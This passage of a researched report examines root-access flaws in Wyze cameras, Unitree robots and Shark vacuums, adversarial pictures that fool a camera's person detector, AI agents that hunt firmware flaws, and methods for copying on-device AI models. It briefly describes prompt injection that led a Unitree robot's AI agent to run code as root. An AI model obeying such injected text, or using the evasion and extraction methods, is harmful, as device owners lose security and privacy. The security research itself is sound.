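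The car was also the more effective disguise, since the detector reported no person at all. With the dog, the detector still found a person, and the owner got no alert only because the score of 0.45 was slightly below Wyze's threshold of 0.50.

The researchers called both pictures "too temperamental for practical use in an attack". The results were inconsistent and changed with the distance from the camera and the angle of the board. A person approaching a house can't easily keep a poster at a constant angle to the camera, and carrying one would look odd to the neighbours.

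SC Media reported that both researchers considered their Wyze work too impractical to threaten owners. In the written study, they apply that judgement only to the props. The settings changes are limited instead by the attacker's need to first get root on the victim's camera. The routes to root in the study involved old firmware, physical possession or being nearby during set-up. The researchers did not demonstrate a way to break into a stranger's camera over the internet.

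### What required root

The experiments are easier to judge when sorted by the access each one required.

| Action | Access required | Useful against someone else's camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing thresholds or labels | Root on the camera under attack | Yes, if the attacker can get root on it |
| Running chosen images and reading exact scores | Root on any similar camera, including a purchased one | Only as preparation |
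| Downloading the V3 and V3 Pro AI files | Knowledge of the download requests, which the researchers got through root on a V3 | Only as preparation |
| Reading the V4's firmware | Possession of a V4 and the equipment to remove its storage chip | Yes, because it revealed a flaw in other V4s |
| Holding up a car or dog picture | None | Possibly, but unreliable |

The attack in the last row does not require root on the victim's camera. The researchers used a rooted camera to find pictures that worked, but a burglar could run the same search on a camera they had bought, then hold up the picture to the victim's.

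A person in front of the camera may also have better options than a poster. Auburn University's *Assistant professor in CSSE exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras* (October 2025) described a laser attack on doorbell cameras. The light bounces inside the lens and distorts the image. At higher intensity, the cameras neither detected nor recorded anything, and they sent the owner no alert that their view was blocked. The attacker needed no access to the device's software. The cameras and conditions were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a thief who can do this from the street has less reason to get root.

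The main advantage of root access for a thief is that it doesn't depend on conditions at the door. An edited threshold works at any angle and for anyone who walks up, and the thief doesn't need to carry a laser or a picture of a car.

### What has changed since 2024

Wyze has fixed the Wi-Fi-name flaw in both the V3 Pro and the V4. The release notes for the V4's July 2024 update list only "Bug fixes", so owners could not have learned of the fix from them.

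In spring 2025, Wyze added a feature called VerifiedView to all three cameras. It embeds a user-linked signature in event videos and live streams at the source. This may help protect the video, but the release notes don't mention the detector or its settings, and an attacker could raise an alert threshold without altering any video.

More security updates followed. In December 2025, Wyze's *Firmware Updates* (2025) announced "important security improvements" for the V4. Older versions of the phone app could not connect to cameras with the new firmware. Wyze released the update gradually, and one owner of five V4s replied that only one had received it, while the other four had just installed an earlier version. The V3 Pro got a security update in February 2026, and on 28 July 2026 Wyze (2026) was testing firmware with further security improvements for the V3 and V3 Pro.

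Wyze has continued to work on these cameras but rarely explains what it has fixed. Its release notes for the three cameras since the study don't mention signing the AI files or checking them for changes. Wyze may have added these protections without announcing them, but someone would have to root a current camera to find out.

Continuous video recording to the cloud could also limit the harm from a suppressed detection. An owner who missed an alert could still find the burglar in the footage, provided the attacker hadn't also used root to interfere with the video. Wyze's *Firmware Updates* (2026) announced in July that new V3 and V3 Pro firmware would support continuous recording once the company had finished the matching app update.

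Getting the firmware, the first stage of the research, might now be slightly harder. When Wyze (2026) released V3 Pro firmware in May, a customer asked why it wasn't on the usual download page. This would be only a minor inconvenience for researchers, since they got the V4's firmware without downloading it.

The detector has probably changed as well. Chen says that Wyze uses customers' feedback to help update its models and deploys the new versions automatically. The scores of 0.87 and 0.45 came from one version of one model in 2024. A newer version might ignore the car or fail on some other picture.

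### One vendor and one detector

All three cameras are made by Wyze, and the AI experiments used the inference program of only one, the V3 Pro. The study therefore can't show how common Wyze's design is. A competitor's camera might keep its settings on a signed volume, run its detector under a limited account or check each downloaded file. Another might have none of these protections and also have a flaw that attackers can reach from the internet. The work on the model format may apply more widely, because other manufacturers can use Ingenic's chips and toolkit.

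They also attacked only the on-camera version of Wyze's person detection, which is the weaker of two. In *Free Person Detection for V4 (at least according to wyze support)*, a thread on Wyze's forum, one customer quotes a product description that calls the on-camera version less powerful than the one included with paid subscriptions. Another complains that Wyze removed on-camera detection from the V4 altogether. A subscriber's video might go through a second detector that the attacker hasn't touched. The researchers didn't test whether that detector would have caught the person behind the car, or whether it would have run at all after the camera reported nobody.

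The researchers planned to return to physical attacks in a second part of the study, about adversarial examples that work in front of a real camera, "so that we don't need to approach a camera while wearing a cardboard box". It doesn't seem to have appeared. In September 2026, HiddenLayer's research page, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, didn't mention it, and the only follow-up appears to be *Hacking Security Camera AI*, a HiddenLayer podcast interview with Schulz about the same research.

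## How are root flaws found in other consumer devices, and what do they expose?

The Wyze researchers got into three cameras by downloading firmware, reading a storage chip, reverse engineering programs and recording network traffic. Researchers who break into robots and vacuums combine much the same methods, because no single method reveals everything. A copy of the firmware doesn't show what the manufacturer's servers will allow, and one of the worst recent flaws was entirely on the server side.

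### Getting hold of the firmware

Most projects start with the firmware, because it contains the programs that may have flaws. If the manufacturer doesn't publish it, other owners may have found a way to get it. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a colleague broke into a Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. They used tools from a community of Unitree owners to install older firmware, then logged in through a flaw that other researchers had published. They found their own root flaw two days after the robot arrived.

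The researchers had tested the attack on old firmware. Unitree asked them to try it on a newer version, where it failed because the robot no longer exposed the messages the attack relied on. They found another route to the same faulty code that day.

Researchers can sometimes extract unpublished firmware. In *A modern tale of blinkenlights*, Cauquil (2025) used cheap equipment to recover the complete firmware of a €12 smartwatch, byte by byte, from the updates to its screen.

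Even a complete firmware image may not include the AI model. Wyze's cameras, for example, downloaded their AI files separately from the main firmware.

### Opening the case

Reading a device's storage chip also reveals data specific to that unit, such as its keys and saved passwords. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum. According to the security firm Aviatrix, the certificate central to the attack came from the vacuum's flash storage.

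Debug ports are connections that engineers use to test a circuit board, and manufacturers often leave them in the finished product. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found exposed debug connectors and an accessible serial port on Unitree's G1 humanoid. A serial port may give access to the bootloader. CareCam Pro cameras had a bootloader credential hard-coded into their software, a flaw disclosed in September 2026. Someone with such a credential can often interrupt the start-up process and get root, but normally has to reach the circuit board first. Even if every unit has the same credential, the attacker would have to repeat this on each camera.

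Opening a device's case can show what the device stores, but not what its servers will accept. A vacuum's storage chip is supposed to hold a certificate, so finding one there isn't evidence of a flaw. Someone had to try the certificate to discover that Shark's servers would accept it for other people's vacuums.

### Reading programs and recording traffic

Reverse engineering shows what a program can do, although the work is slow and often incomplete. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that one large program on Unitree's G1 supervised 26 others. Unitree had encrypted the settings files in two layers. The researchers recovered the outer layer's key, which was the same on several G1s, but only partly worked out the inner layer.

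Researchers record a device's traffic to learn what it does. The same team captured ten minutes of the G1's messages to outside servers, reading them inside the robot before it encrypted them. The robot sent a report on its battery, joints, running services and other internal conditions every five minutes.

This evidence doesn't support the most alarming claim about the robot, that it sent audio and visual data to external servers without consent. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) makes this claim in the summary of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, but the paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre says that their limited inspection could not confirm it. They had seen the audio and video streams inside the robot, and ten minutes is long enough to capture only two or three of its regular reports.

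An outsider without access to the device's programs learns even less. The blogger Wada tested an iRobot Roomba i2 from his home network. He could read the vacuum's name, firmware version and list of features without logging in. Its only open connection was encrypted and rejected the default passwords he tried. His test gives some indication of how exposed the vacuum is to a guest on the Wi-Fi, but little indication of what someone with its firmware might find.

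### Malformed inputs and hacking contests

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on many random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is good at finding memory errors, but on a camera or robot, researchers must either emulate the firmware or test on physical hardware. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) note in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that emulation takes substantial effort and hardware testing is slow.

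Many root flaws never cause a crash. A server that accepts the wrong certificate, for example, is working as configured. Fuzzing can also miss memory errors that depend on unusual timing. Bajaj and colleagues found a Linux kernel bug that had survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing and code review, because it appeared only when one part of a networking component sent data at almost the same moment as another part changed the component's configuration.

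Their attack on that bug won $10,000 from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for working attacks on Linux. Contests such as Pwn2Own also require competitors to show that a flaw can be exploited, which makes the result more convincing than a warning from an automated tool. But contests cover only the products on their lists, and someone who wins by taking control of a camera has little reason to study its AI model.

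### AI agents that analyse firmware

Bajaj and colleagues used AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on the results, to look for flaws in real firmware from small embedded devices. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the agent reverse-engineering tools. The agent first identified open-source projects inside the firmware. Manufacturers often copy such code and then fall behind on its security fixes. The agent then checked for known flaws, read the projects' source code for new ones, and checked whether the faulty code was reachable in the product.

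The agent still needed people to test its ideas. It asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records nearby Bluetooth traffic, and recommended brands and models. A person also had to operate the devices.

One false alarm shows why these tests matter. The agent reported blank Bluetooth encryption keys in the firmware. The firmware did contain the code for this, but the product's settings never activated it, and the recorded traffic wasn't encrypted. Unencrypted traffic may also be a weakness, but it isn't the one the agent reported. The agent corrected itself after a human operator pushed it to validate the finding. When the researchers asked for vulnerabilities without these steps, they got guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong.

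Bajaj and colleagues don't name the products or give details because the manufacturers are still dealing with the flaws. Their account is good evidence that agents help with firmware, but it can't show how often the agents succeed. The researchers also note that their models lacked the security specialisation of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, so newer systems may need less help.

Other researchers have built agents specifically for firmware. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes three, including FirmAgent, which uses fuzzing to find where outside data enters the firmware and then has agents analyse where it goes. All three look for mistakes in handling input, so they might catch something like Wyze's Wi-Fi-name flaw. They would miss a server permission flaw because server permissions aren't in the firmware.

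*Mjolnir*'s own system examines the root-of-trust firmware and chip designs that start-up checks depend on, and it found previously unknown bugs in production projects. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design. Agents may therefore find flaws in the protections against root access as well as new ways to gain it.

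Carrying out an attack is a separate task from finding a flaw. In *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), agents found and exploited flaws, but only in practice environments designed to be vulnerable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an agent on the G1 itself, where it mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's servers. The researchers withheld the final logins for ethical reasons, so the test did not fully support their claim of "autonomous exploitation capability". Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent.

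It is unclear whether AI has made attacks faster. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a review of AI vulnerability research, that AI agents had discovered, checked and patched real software flaws without human help, but that the time from a flaw's disclosure to attacks on it had not changed noticeably. Their data cover software in general, and home devices could differ.

### UniPwn: the same mistake in a robot

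UniPwn, a flaw in Unitree robots that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025, closely resembles the Wyze flaw. Owners connect the robots to Wi-Fi by sending them the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robots ran part of that text as a command with root access.

Unitree had tried to restrict who could send the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that the robots accepted only encrypted messages and checked that the sender was a legitimate user. But Unitree had built the same keys into every robot, and anyone who used them to encrypt one fixed word passed the check. Makris had already published the keys that July.

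The attack worked only within Bluetooth range, so the attacker had to be nearby, though not necessarily in the same room. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the US government's record of the flaw, says the models share firmware. A researcher could therefore learn how to attack the others by buying the cheapest one.

Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable, meaning an infected robot could find and infect others without human help. This is plausible, since the robots have Bluetooth and all accept the same keys. The published examples include restarting a robot, and Laflamme used UniPwn to log in to his Go2, but neither shows one robot infecting another. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), another vulnerability record, lists the flaw as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is wormable.

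With root, an attacker could use everything the robot senses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list a depth camera, two microphones, a laser scanner and satellite positioning on the G1. They also found that the robot passed audio, video and laser scans between its programs without encryption, so someone on the same local network could collect them by listening to the traffic. For a spy already on that network, root might add little except lasting access and control of the robot's movements.

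### UniBLEed: the chatbot and the Bluetooth server

In August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two more ways to get root on the G1 EDU. The official records cover only G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2, although the write-up's subtitle refers to root on "any" G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other robots.

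One path, CVE-2026-76639, went through the robot's AI chatbot. Users can upload files to add to the chatbot's knowledge. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the chatbot service barely checked their names. An attacker could choose a name that made the robot save the file in a different folder, a flaw called path traversal. Laflamme put a file where another service would trust it, and that service ran it as root.

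*CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists two other weaknesses in the chain. The robot let outsiders send messages to its internal programs without logging in, and it stored a fixed key where any program could read it. The attacker had to be nearby on the network. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) specifies an Ethernet connection or the robot's own Wi-Fi.

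This attack didn't require fooling the chatbot's language model, and the same mistake in a photo-upload service would have been just as useful. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe something closer to an attack on the AI. They used prompt injection (giving an AI system text that it wrongly follows as instructions) to make a Unitree robot's AI agent run code as root. The AI was therefore the way to root, which reverses the usual order of the attacks in this report.

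The other UniBLEed path, CVE-2026-76640, began over Bluetooth. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. The weakness was in the servers, which decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account. Laflamme could then change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join his own network.

He got root through a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. This let him change what the program would run next. As a common defence, the robot loaded the program at an unpredictable address, but he used the chatbot flaw to find it.

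INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) says that an attacker needs no pairing or credentials. The robot itself requires neither, but Laflamme's demonstration needed a Unitree account, which anyone could get. That requirement would hardly have stopped an attacker, although it might have left Unitree with a record of the requests.

Paganini describes this path as wormable too. Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room, which is better evidence than there is for UniPwn but doesn't show what would happen in a warehouse. Each new infection also depended on Unitree's server returning another robot's key, and the company had fixed that flaw before publication.

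These are only some of Unitree's recent flaws. Laflamme's earlier Go2 attacks gave an attacker persistent root access that a button on the controller could trigger. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another command-injection flaw in the Go2 from October 2026. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are available and affordable, so these flaws don't necessarily make Unitree less secure than its rivals.

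### Shark: one certificate for many homes

The Shark flaw had the longest reach of these cases because it worked over the internet. Shark vacuums use a certificate to prove that they are genuine when they exchange messages with Amazon's cloud service. The server should accept each certificate only for messages to and from its own vacuum. But Malwarebytes explains that the certificate tokay0 extracted worked for any Shark device in the same Amazon cloud region.

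Giving each device its own certificate doesn't help if the server lets every certificate do everything. DJI's servers had a similar flaw in how they handled security tokens.

CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* says an attacker would have to know or guess a particular vacuum's serial number to target it. That may have been easier than it sounds, since tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers while watching one region for 24 hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply linked to the feature that runs commands. That smaller number is a better estimate of how many were vulnerable, but it isn't a count of hacked vacuums, since tokay0 ran commands only on two that he owned.

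On the second vacuum, tokay0 could control movement and read the stored home map and Wi-Fi password. Models with a camera also exposed live video. The vacuum stored the password in plain text, so a thief or spy could use it to attack other devices in the home even after Shark fixed the server.

### Distance and spread

| Flaw | Where the attacker must be | Does one device lead to others? | What root exposed |
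|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | In Bluetooth range | Yes, through keys built into every robot. Automatic spread is claimed but not shown. | Sensor data and movement |
| UniBLEed, chatbot path | On Ethernet or the robot's Wi-Fi | Nobody demonstrated spread by this path alone. | Video, audio and movement |
| UniBLEed, Bluetooth path | In Bluetooth range, with internet access and a Unitree account | Yes, in a test with two robots | Video, audio and movement |
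| Shark certificate | Anywhere on the internet | Yes, within one cloud region | Video on some models, home maps, Wi-Fi passwords and movement |
| CareCam Pro bootloader credential | Normally at the camera's circuit board | Only if the attacker can reach each camera | Potentially whatever the camera stores or records |

Attackers may not need root to take control of a device. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a flaw in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog for armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch its camera feeds and steer it.

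Most publicly known robot flaws can be exploited without touching the device. In December 2026, a group linked to DEF CON launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The true share of flaws that require physical access is probably higher, since researchers have less reason to look for and report them.

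### Demonstrations and real intrusions

The Unitree and Shark attacks described above were demonstrations by researchers, but the 2021 breach of Verkada's security cameras was a real intrusion. Oesch and colleagues cite an August 2024 press release from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took action against the company over its security. They report that the hackers got physical addresses, audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials, as well as the live video.

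The cameras ran AI models, but this account doesn't mention root access to them. It attributes the breach to poor basic security at the company.

Strangers took over the cameras and controls of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Researchers had shown at DEF CON in 2024 that they could spy on owners through Ecovacs devices, but the strangers may not have used the same flaws or had root access. An investor's summary is also weak evidence for the details of the attacks.

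It is less clear whether attackers have exploited the flaws in Unitree's robots. The security company Rescana claims in the title of its *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* that attackers are exploiting the UniBLEed flaws, but neither The Hacker News nor Paganini reports an attack on anyone else's robot. According to CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth flaw is not on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. That doesn't rule out an attack, especially on such a specialised product, but without a named victim or technical evidence, Rescana's claim is unproven.

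Unitree may have described an earlier intrusion. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes Unitree as saying that "hackers" had illegally obtained a management key for a cloud service used by its Go1 robot dog and changed data and programs on users' machines. It is unclear whether Unitree meant criminals or the researchers who had exposed the backdoor.

### Did anyone examine the AI model?

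The Wyze study is unusual because it went on to examine the model after gaining root access. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined the G1's services, encryption and communications, but don't report analysing its model weights. Accounts of the Shark flaw describe cameras, maps and passwords, but don't indicate that tokay0 tested a model.

UniBLEed comes closest to an attack on the AI models themselves. Paganini quotes Laflamme saying that an attacker could replace or backdoor the G1's ResNet models, a common type of image-recognition network. Laflamme also mentions tampering with perception and turning off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds. Root access would probably allow all of this, but the published accounts don't show him doing any of it.

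This gap in the research partly reflects what attackers want. A spy can use a live video feed immediately, while a copied obstacle detector is useful mainly to a competitor or someone planning a more elaborate attack. A Wi-Fi password also gives an attacker access to the rest of the home network. Researchers have less reason to examine the models too, since a video of a hijacked robot is enough to convince most manufacturers and owners that a flaw is serious. The models may still have been poorly protected. On the G1, for instance, nobody has publicly reported whether an attacker with root could copy the models and run them elsewhere.

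## Can an attacker with root copy the model?

On most devices, an attacker with root can copy the model file, and often someone without root can too. Anyone can download a phone app or a published firmware image, and many of these contain models in readable form. Root matters more when the device fetches its model after installation, decrypts it only for use, or runs unpublished firmware.

To run a copied model file on another computer, an attacker also needs software that can read its format and prepare the inputs correctly. Recovering a version they can retrain or differentiate is harder still. Retraining and many attacks on a model's inputs depend on differentiation, which means calculating how much a small change in each weight or input would change the output. The Wyze researchers copied the AI files of two cameras but ran the detector only on a camera, because it needed the camera's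 own accelerator.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Is root necessary? | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file from storage | An app package, a firmware image or the device | Not if the model comes with the app or a published image. Usually yes if the device downloads it later. | Encryption or an unknown format |
| Capturing the model from memory | A device the attacker controls, with the model loaded | Usually | Getting the app to load the model, then finding where it begins and ends |
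| Recovering the model from machine code | The complete program and a computer that can run it | Only if the attacker can't get or run the program another way | Obfuscated code and missing quantization scales |

### Reading models out of apps

Anyone can unpack an Android app's package. An attacker then looks for file names or machine-learning libraries that suggest the app contains a model.

In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), Xu, Liu and colleagues did this for the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 Google Play categories. Of these 16,500 apps, 211 used deep learning, and they extracted 176 models from 71 of them. Nayan and colleagues later mistakenly gave 211 as the number of models.

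Xu and colleagues could determine whether 120 models were protected. Developers had obfuscated 47 of them, for example by removing meaningful layer names. Of those 47, 23 were also encrypted or in a custom format that the tools could not read. The other 73 models had none of these protections.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with on-device machine learning. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. The study identified encryption by how random a file's bytes looked. It did not count obfuscation as protection, because an attacker can run a model without knowing what its layers are called. On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

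Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise on about 210,000 apps from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 different ones, since many apps use the same model. Almost half of all the copies (48.81%) had no protection, as did 33.83% of the different models. These are shares of models, while the 41% is a share of apps, so comparing them doesn't show whether protection improved after 2020. Within their own collection, however, Nayan and colleagues found that the unprotected share was still rising.

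None of these surveys required root access to read the app packages. But Sun and colleagues also found 109 apps that contained a machine-learning library and no model, so these apps must download one later. Android prevents apps from reading each other's private files, so copying a model stored among those files would normally require root.

### A census of Apple's own models

Agyemang and colleagues studied Apple models that do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging. Their 2026 census covers 1,137 artifacts, including complete models, compiled bundles and loose weight files.

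According to the study, 644 of these came from firmware that Apple distributes publicly, 463 from a jailbroken virtual iPhone and 30 from an old iPhone X. The virtual iPhone also had models that Apple delivers after set-up, which the firmware images lacked. Apple often ships the same file on several platforms, so the total counts some models more than once. For example, all 22 of the iPad's files in one format were identical to the iPhone's.

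The researchers' software classified 368 of the 1,137 artifacts as having readable parameters. Some were easy to classify because their format or model type stores the weights openly. For compiled bundles, the software sampled up to 64 KiB of each weight file and read up to 4,096 four-byte numbers from the sample, trying seven possible starting points. A file passed if at least 95% of the numbers were finite and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was below one million.

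The limit on spread separates weights from encrypted data. Encrypted bytes look random, and more than 99% of random four-byte patterns are finite numbers, but many of those numbers are enormous, while real weights are usually small. A sample of all zeros also passes, but it reveals nothing about the model.

Agyemang and colleagues found that 43 of the 281 weight files that passed did so only because every number in the sample was the same. Their stricter count leaves out these 43 files, which held more than half of the supposedly readable data. That leaves 238 files and reduces the data from 370 MiB to 177 MiB. The stricter count may exclude too much, since a file that starts with zeros can contain weights further on. The researchers did not recalculate how many of the 368 artifacts would remain.

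The other 769 artifacts were not necessarily encrypted, since the software found no encryption in any format it recognised and may have missed readable weights outside the samples. The census is therefore good evidence that Apple leaves many models readable, but the exact share is uncertain.

The researchers then tried to run the compiled bundles on an ordinary Mac. Apple's desktop tools couldn't load them because the bundles lacked a small file that phones don't need. The researchers wrote software that extracted each network's description and weights, rewrote them in a format the tools could load, and tested the result by making a prediction.

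This worked for 155 of the 855 bundles examined. The success rate was low mainly because 689 of the bundles did not contain the kind of description that the software converts. Of these, 566 worked through Apple's own runtime instead. Only 11 bundles had the right description and still failed.

Even the 155 successes may not behave exactly as they do on a phone. The researchers assumed that the desktop and phone software would give the same results. They also could not fully reconstruct the US English text-message filter. Its network takes a grid of 512 by 256 numbers as input, and the software that turns a message into that grid was missing from what they had collected. They wrote a substitute, which let them run the network but not reproduce the filter's real decisions.

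### Quantization is not encryption

Agyemang and colleagues found 262 quantized artifacts. Someone who opens such a file may see whole numbers instead of the decimals they expected, but turning them back takes one line of arithmetic:

w = s(q − z)

Here, w is the weight, q is the stored whole number, s is the scale (the size of one step) and z is the zero point (the whole number that represents a weight of zero). If s = 0.02, q = 37 and z = 0, then w = 0.02 × (37 − 0) = 0.74.

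Quantization may have rounded a weight from 0.7437 to 0.74, and the attacker can't recover the lost digits. But the device also computes with 0.74, so the attacker's copy is as accurate as the one in the product.

The formula contains no secret key. The device needs the scale and zero point to interpret its own weights, so a standard model file stores them alongside the whole numbers. Even without the scale, the attacker would know the relative sizes of the weights that share it. For example, if z = 0, a weight stored as 74 is twice as large as one stored as 37, whatever the scale. To recover the actual values of those weights, the attacker would need to find only the scale.

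### Catching the model after decryption

Encryption normally hides a stored model only until the app decrypts it into RAM to run it. Sun and colleagues built a tool to copy the decrypted model from RAM.

The researchers ran each app on their own phone, using a tool that inserted code to track when the app reserved and released memory. By default, the tool copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them, by which time the app had finished loading and decrypting the model. The tool then searched the copied blocks for signs of a model, such as typical layer names. If the model's format was unknown, the tool looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

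The researchers selected 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. They extracted models from 18 of those, or 62%, although the paper gives the rate as 66%. The other apps weren't necessarily safer, since some required a local bank account or a phone number from a region where the researchers couldn't get one.

Many apps bought their models from the same suppliers, so the 18 successes exposed models used in 347 apps. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files into an archive and then encrypted the archive, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory.

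Android normally prevents one app from reading another's memory, so this route usually requires root. An attacker may be able to do it without root by adding the monitoring code to a modified copy of the app. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which the next section covers, are meant to block this route.

### Recovering a model from machine code

Some products contain the model as a compiled program instead of a model file. A deep-learning compiler can translate a network's layers into machine-code functions for a particular processor. An attacker who copies the program can run it, but can't easily retrain the network or see its structure.

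*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reverses this process. The tool first uses Ghidra, a standard reverse-engineering program, to turn the machine code into something closer to source code. In programs from one of the two compilers the paper covers, each function checks the size of its inputs, and these checks reveal the dimensions of the data.

The tool then uses the dimensions to narrow down what each function might do, and asks a language model, GPT-4o, to choose among the remaining possibilities based on the code.

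Some layers also have settings that the tool must recover. In a convolution, a small grid of weights moves across an image. The stride is how far it moves each time, and the padding is the border added around the image. The settings must satisfy this equation, in which the half-brackets mean rounding down:

output height = ⌊(input height + 2 × padding − grid height) / stride⌋ + 1

Suppose the input is 224 pixels high, the grid is 7 and the output is 112. The tool tries small whole numbers for the stride and padding until the equation works. A stride of 1 would require negative padding, which is impossible. A stride of 2 with a padding of 3 gives ⌊223 / 2⌋ + 1 = 112, so the tool uses those values.

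Finally, the tool runs the program on any input of the right shape and monitors its memory. If one function writes its result to an address that another function reads, the corresponding layers are connected. The tool also copies the weights from memory, then rebuilds the whole network in PyTorch, a common framework for training models.

The attacker needs the complete program and a computer that can run and monitor it. If the program is in a public firmware image and runs on other hardware, the attacker does not need root on the original device. If it works only with the product's own hardware, the attacker may have to monitor it on the device, which would normally require root.

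Li and colleagues recovered nearly identical models from the 88 programs without quantization that they tested, but they had to correct some of the tool's mistakes, a few by hand. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had compiled all the programs themselves from 12 common image models, and none used deliberate obfuscation, which they acknowledge could defeat parts of the method.

Weights were harder to recover from quantized programs because the compiler can combine a layer's scale with other multiplications in the code. In those cases, the tool could recover each layer's weights only up to an unknown factor. To find the factors, the researchers gave the original program 5,000 images, recorded its answers and trained only the missing factors so that the recovered model would give the same answers.

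Across eight quantized programs, the recovered model's top label out of 1,000 matched the original's 72% of the time on average. The lowest match rate was 26.4%, for a small model. These copies are much weaker than the 88 others, but much better than copies made without the recovered weights. When the researchers trained weights from scratch, using the correct structure and the same 5,000 images, the best copy matched only 0.6% of the time.

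### Running it elsewhere and retraining it

A model in a common format with ordinary inputs is easy to reuse. Sun and colleagues say that more than 81% of the apps they studied contained directly usable models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, reports that a tool called DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). DeMistify analyses the code around the model as well as the model file, so it can avoid some guesswork about inputs.

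Developers can make a copied model harder to use by hiding which inputs it takes. One malware-detection app left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model used as inputs. Sun and colleagues recovered the list by watching the app decrypt it.

Retraining takes further work because mobile formats usually leave out the information a framework needs to compute gradients. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that restore it. REOM converts a phone model through ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. TIM rebuilds the network, fills in settings that conversion for phones removed, and reconstructs the app's code for preparing inputs and reading outputs. REDLC produces retrainable models from compiled programs.

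These tools don't need any extra secret from the manufacturer. An attacker who has the weights and can work out the model's structure needs only engineering work to make a working copy.

### Why published attacks often fail in practice

Nayan and colleagues reviewed 25 published extraction attacks and found public code for only ten. Two graduate students had up to a week to make each project work, and they reproduced eight. This is a poor record for the research field, but the other 17 attacks may still be possible, because the team had no code to test 15 of them.

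An attacker with root may not need most of the 25 methods. Fourteen infer the model from signals such as power use, timing or memory traffic, and seven from its answers. Only four take models from apps or their memory. The team reproduced three of those, and the fourth had no public code.

Attacking new apps was harder than reproducing a paper's results. Nayan and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' memory tool on ten encrypted models from their own collection and recovered no complete, usable models. Ruimin Sun is an author of both papers, so a misunderstanding of the tool probably didn't cause the failure. Some apps blocked the monitoring code or never ran their models. The tool also didn't reliably identify where a model began and ended in memory.

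The memory tool also handled only two model formats, and just 27 different encrypted models in the collection used them. Many research tools are built for TensorFlow, Google's older framework, which accounted for only about 7% of the models. Root access doesn't solve the format problem, because it gives the attacker a model's bytes but not a way to interpret them. Huang and colleagues still list custom encryption and custom frameworks as an open problem for attackers in 2026.

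However, this evidence is mostly about automatic tools. A person who wants a particular model can study its format by hand, as the Wyze researchers did. Language models are also making that work easier. In the NeuroDeX tests, GPT-4o mini identified about a third of the functions in programs from one compiler, while the stronger GPT-4.1 identified nearly all. Both models are now old, so an unusual format probably delays an attacker less than it did in 2024.

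### What is the copy worth?

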